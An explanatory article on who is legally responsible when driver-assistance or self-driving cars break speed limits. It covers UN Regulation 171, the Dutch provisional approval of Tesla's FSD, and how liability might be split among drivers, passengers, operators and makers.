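The law is simpler when someone on board is still the driver. Police in Colorado ticketed a driver for doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone, and the driver blamed the driver-assistance system. That may explain the speeding, since some systems choose the speed, but it is a weak legal defence because the driver was there to supervise and could have read the speedometer and braked.

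UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance in Europe and elsewhere, also leaves responsibility with the driver in every case. According to the text on EUR-Lex, when the driver initiates a manoeuvre, the system only assists and does not ensure that the manoeuvre complies with national traffic rules. When the system initiates a manoeuvre, or the driver confirms one it suggests, full compliance may still be impossible because the rules are complex and vary between countries. Under the regulation, the driver's continued involvement compensates for this.

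That works only if the driver is paying attention. Regulation 171 warns that drivers trust a better system more and supervise it less. The Law Commissions responded to the same weakness by removing the user-in-charge's duty to watch the road. Regulation 171 keeps that duty and relies on the car to keep the driver involved.

The regulation's drafters expected the system to help drivers keep to the speed limit, but drivers can choose a higher speed. Tesla's request to let its cars keep up with faster traffic would transfer part of that choice to the software, though the driver would still get any speeding ticket.

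Europe has not approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as a system that drives by itself. Tesla used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation, which lets a national authority provisionally approve technology that does not fit existing rules. The approval is valid only in that country until the European Commission authorises it for the whole EU, but other countries may accept it in the meantime. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, granted the approval in the Netherlands, and Flanders later accepted the system.

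These approvals concern the vehicle and do not change the speed limit. If a Tesla drives at 44 km/h on a 30 km/h street in Brussels, as the Belgian testers reported, the supervising driver can get a fine even though the system is approved and the screen shows a limit of 50. It would be fairer for the maker to face a penalty as well when its software repeatedly displays the wrong limit. An approval authority can demand that the maker correct the software, but this does not refund the driver's fine.

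### Should whoever overrides the car be responsible?

It seems fair that anyone who may override the car should be responsible for the result. Otherwise a passenger could demand 75 mph in a 65 mph zone and the maker would be fined. British law follows this principle, since a user-in-charge who takes control also takes on a driver's liability. German law does too, since the supervisor may approve manoeuvres but must use that power carefully.

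Unlike most passengers, the user-in-charge sits at the controls and must be fit to drive, and the supervisor receives data about the scene. The car will not carry out a manoeuvre the supervisor has approved if it is dangerous. A passenger in the back of a robotaxi may have a poor view of the road, no licence and no idea what the sensors have detected. Koopman's examples include passengers who are children or drunk. Making such a passenger liable would give a crash victim someone to blame, but it would not improve the decision.

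Liability would not always deter a competent adult either. Suppose an override raises the chance of a crash by 1 in 10,000, and the crash would do $2 million of harm to other people, so the expected harm is $200. A passenger with savings of $20,000 can lose no more than that, so the expected cost to the passenger is only $2. If catching the flight is worth $50, the passenger gains by using the override even though the expected harm to others is four times the benefit. Compulsory insurance would ensure that victims are paid, but it would deter the passenger only if each use affected the premium.

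Making someone legally responsible also does not make them able to carry out a driver's duties. Germany's separate rules for remote driving, in force since December 2025, treat the person at the remote controls as the driver. Bird & Bird ask how that person could put out a warning triangle after a breakdown or wait at the scene of an accident. A passenger whom the law declared responsible for an override would be at the scene but unable to control the car.

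The maker also decides whether an override exists. A company that puts a "drive faster" button in a robotaxi has chosen to let passengers break the speed limit, so it should not be able to pass the whole penalty to whoever presses it. The same reasoning applies to a learned policy that obeys a passenger's unlawful spoken request, because the maker trained the policy, tested it and left out a check that would have blocked the request.

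Fault for a violation may be difficult to prove. Japan has asked the UN working group to consider rules specifically for systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. It is concerned that investigators may be unable to see why such a model acted as it did or to reproduce its behaviour. The UN texts require the car to record safety-related data, which could show when a passenger made a request and what the car did next, but not necessarily whether the car sped up because of the request. According to a British paper for the same group, responsibility could also become unclear if one company gets approval for the driving system and another builds it into a car.

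Responsibility could instead depend on each person's part in the decision. A passenger who invents an emergency would be responsible for the lie, like someone who makes a false emergency call. An operator would be responsible for carelessly approving a manoeuvre, and the maker for how the car carried it out. A passenger who honestly reports smoke or an attacker, and leaves the decision to the car or its operator, would not be treated as the driver for asking for help.
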